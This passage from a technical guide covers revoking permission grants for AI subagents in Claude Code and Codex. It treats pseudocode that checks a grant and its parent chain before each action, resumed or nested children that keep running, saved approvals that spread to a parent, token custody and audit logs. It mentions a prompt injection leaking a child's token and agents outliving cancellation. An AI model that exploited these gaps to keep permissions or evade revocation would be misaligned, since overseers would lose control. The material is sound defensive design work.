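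| An issuer revokes a token | Services that check with the issuer refuse that token | Credentials derived from it and work already accepted |

In one set of tests, an action that was already scheduled still went through after a cancellation, and also after the system had retired the permission in its central record. It failed only when the service responsible for carrying out the action checked the permission itself and refused it because it had been retired.

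For a subagent, the checks therefore belong in the network proxy and the tool servers. Before each action that relies on a grant, the host program could run something like this:

```
may_use_grant(child, run, action):
    grant = find_grant(child, run)
    if grant is missing, ended or past its expiry:
        return refused("no live grant")
    if grant.approval has been withdrawn:
        return refused("approval withdrawn")
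    for each agent from child up to the first agent:
        if agent has been cancelled:
            return refused("cancelled")
    if action is not within grant.permissions:
        return refused("outside the grant")
    if grant.uses_left is 0:
        return refused("no uses left")
    grant.uses_left = grant.uses_left - 1
    return allowed
```

The loop stops the queued test child at its first action because its parent is cancelled, even though nobody has cancelled the child directly. In DelegateGuard's tests, a fixed allowlist let all five workers act after their task was cancelled, while checking the whole chain stopped all five. The loop adds little overhead because chains of agents are short.

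With ordinary attenuation, following a subagent's chain of parents also leads to whoever granted its permission. An elevated child's extra permission comes from the issuer instead, so the procedure checks that approval separately. If an administrator withdraws the standing rule behind a grant, the child loses the extra permission even if its parent is still working.

A check before each action can't stop an action that has already started, so the host program also has to close the child's open connections and stop its processes. It should end the grant first, because otherwise the child might restart with its permission intact.

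If the parent crashes, the child's grant might never be revoked. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that lapse unless the parent keeps proving it is still running. If each proof were valid for 30 seconds, the child would keep its permission for at most about 30 seconds after the parent crashed.

Canceling a grant is harder when several parents share one child, because cutting off one parent shouldn't remove permissions that the child holds through another. *VERA* (2026) deals with this case. A host program can avoid the problem by giving each elevated child a single parent.

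### Resuming a finished child

In Claude Code, a message from the parent can restart a child that has finished. According to Anthropic, this starts a new run under the same agent ID, with the child's full history and original set of tools. If a grant named only the child `notes-7f3a`, it would also match the new run. The procedure above therefore looks up the grant by both child and run, so the resumed child needs a new grant.

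Claude can also resume a child that stopped at its `maxTurns` limit, so the limit can't serve as an expiry. If the user stopped the child, Claude Code refuses the parent's message and tells Claude that the agent was cancelled. Once the user resumes the child by typing into its transcript, messages from Claude can resume it again.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't state whether an MCP server defined in the child's role file reconnects when the child is resumed. Reconnection seems likely, because the child keeps its tool set. A cautious developer would assume that resuming the release notes child restores its access to the site.

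Codex gives a resumed child its parent's current command rules, provided both load rules from the same folders and have the same administrator rules. These include any commands the developer has approved for the parent since the child finished.

A child's history is still a risk after its old grant is gone. Suppose the test child finishes, and the parent resumes it with a new grant to search the web for an error message. The child's context still contains the test log, which may quote source code, and the child can now send that code out. Together, the two narrow grants would give one agent the combination of capabilities that the developer split the job to avoid. An elevated child should therefore run only once, and the next job should go to a new child with an empty context. Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan agents already run only once, because they return no agent ID and Claude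 can't resume them.

### Children of an elevated child

OpenAI sets Codex's default nesting depth to one, so a child can't start children of its own. Claude Code allows three layers. If the host program leaves the grant out when it calculates inherited permissions, the grant doesn't reach the lower layers. The exception in Claude Code is a fork, which gets its parent conversation's exact tools. A fork of the release notes child would therefore get the tools that contact the site. The role file for the release notes reader prevents this by leaving `Agent` out of the child's tool list.

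Nested children can also keep running after the child that started them finishes. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session and fork mode is off, a child doesn't wait for its background children, and any that finish later report to the main conversation. Shell commands can also keep running after a child's turn ends. A child's report therefore doesn't prove that its work has stopped, and ending a grant has to include stopping everything the child started.

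### When one approval becomes a standing rule

Codex lets a user save a command approval as a rule so that it doesn't ask again. The change *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* made a rule saved from a child's request apply to other threads. Its author reasoned that a saved approval should spread by default because threads with the same permission profile should eventually share their rule changes, but expected to rethink this as Codex's permissions changed.

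In a test included in the change, a child asks to run `touch subagent-allow-prefix.txt`, which creates an empty file, and the user approves the command and saves the rule. The test then deletes the file and has the parent run the same command. Codex runs it without asking for approval.

When a user permanently allows a command for a child in Codex, the parent gets the same permission. This is convenient for users, who probably think they are answering Codex rather than one of its agents and won't want to allow a harmless command again for every child. But an elevated child is meant to have a permission that its parent lacks. Codex also writes the rule to a file that later sessions load. If the developer saved a rule for `make test` at the test child's request, the parent could later run the tests outside the sandbox.

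According to a comment in the code, OpenAI exempted the reviewing agent because shared rules could influence it or silently approve commands. Silent approval is also a problem for a restricted parent.

A saved approval can also become wrong without anyone changing the rule. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script. A saved rule for `make test` has the second weakness, because edits to the project can change what the command runs.

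Lasting answers to a background child's prompt cause a similar problem in Claude Code. Inline MCP servers, which are defined in a role file, work better as temporary grants because they disconnect when the child finishes and leave no saved rule. But the role file stays on disk, so the next child with that role gets the same access.

For an elevated child, the permission prompt should offer only answers that expire when the child ends. A developer who is tired of approving the same site can separately write a standing rule for the child's role, with the rule's full scope visible.

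### What revocation can't undo

Ending a grant stops further use of it, but can't take back a search query that has reached the site or remove the release notes from the child's or the parent's context. Zhu and Wang treat repairing past actions as a separate job that needs its own authorisation. If a child has published a comment, for example, someone needs permission to delete it.

Files are easier to clean up if the sandbox has kept them in one place. The test child can write only to `/tmp/upgrade-tests`, so the host program can remove everything the tests wrote by deleting that folder. If the child could write to the whole home folder, the developer would have to work out what had changed.

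A copied credential may be the worst case, because the copy can keep working after the grant ends. Suppose the release notes were private and the child held a long-lived access token. If a prompt injection made the child reveal the token, the developer would have to replace it, which could break other programs that use it. A token that expired after ten minutes would limit the thief's access to that period.

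Never giving the child the token is safer still. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a "custodian" that keeps the credentials, checks the grant and carries out the matching operation itself. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, also proposes hiding the underlying tokens from agents. If the host program acts as the custodian, it can cut off the child immediately. If it also uses short-lived tokens, their expiry limits the damage if one leaks from the host.

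### What the log has to record

After a leak, an investigator has to answer a question that Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, puts roughly as whose chain of authorisation led to this action, and where it broke policy. The log needs enough detail to answer it:

| Question | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Who granted the permission? | The person, rule or reviewing model that approved it, and the exact prompt or rule |
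| Who received it? | The child's ID and run number, its chain of parents, its model, and the contents of its role file |
| Why? | The user's request, the stated purpose and the full task message |
| What did it allow? | The grant, the child's complete permissions and the ceiling at the time |
| What did the child do with it? | Each action's time, target and result, including refusals and their reasons |
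| How did it end? | The time, the cause, and confirmation that connections and processes had stopped |

The log should include refused requests, because a child that was refused access to six other sites before reporting deserves a closer look. The fetching tool should log web page requests, since a proxy that doesn't decrypt HTTPS can record only the host.

Claude Code keeps a transcript for each child and deletes it after 30 days by default. Transcripts help show what the child did, but they are stored in the user's home folder, where any program with the user's rights can change them. The host program should therefore write its log somewhere no agent can reach. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) also has the user sign a record of the scope and time limits, which goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. That is probably more than one developer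 on a laptop needs, but it would help in a company where the people running the agents could otherwise rewrite the record.

The log can leak secrets, because a task message may contain a pasted password. It therefore needs its own access limits and a deletion date.

### Closing the two grants

For the library upgrade, the end of the log might look like this:

| Time | Child | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
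| 14:02 | `notes-7f3a` | Starts with access to `docs.example.org` |
| 14:02 | `tests-b210` | Starts `make test` in the copy of the project |
| 14:06 | `notes-7f3a` | Reports nine breaking changes after 12 requests, and its grant ends |
| 14:11 | `notes-7f3a` | The parent sends a follow-up question, and the host program refuses to resume the child |
| 14:19 | `tests-b210` | Reports three failed tests, and its grant ends |

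At 14:06 the host program marks the first grant as ended, closes the child's connections and stops the fetching server. The parent's follow-up question would need a new child and a new approval, and by 14:11 the parent has read source code that it could put in the new child's task. The developer instead looks up the answer in the full release notes, which the host program sent them directly.

At 14:19 the host program ends the second grant, stops any processes the tests left running, saves the test log and deletes `/tmp/upgrade-tests`. The parent finds that all three failed tests call `parse_file`, which version 5 renames. It tells the developer that the upgrade would break the build until someone changes those calls. The parent can still only read the repository, so the developer has to make the changes or give another agent permission to make them.
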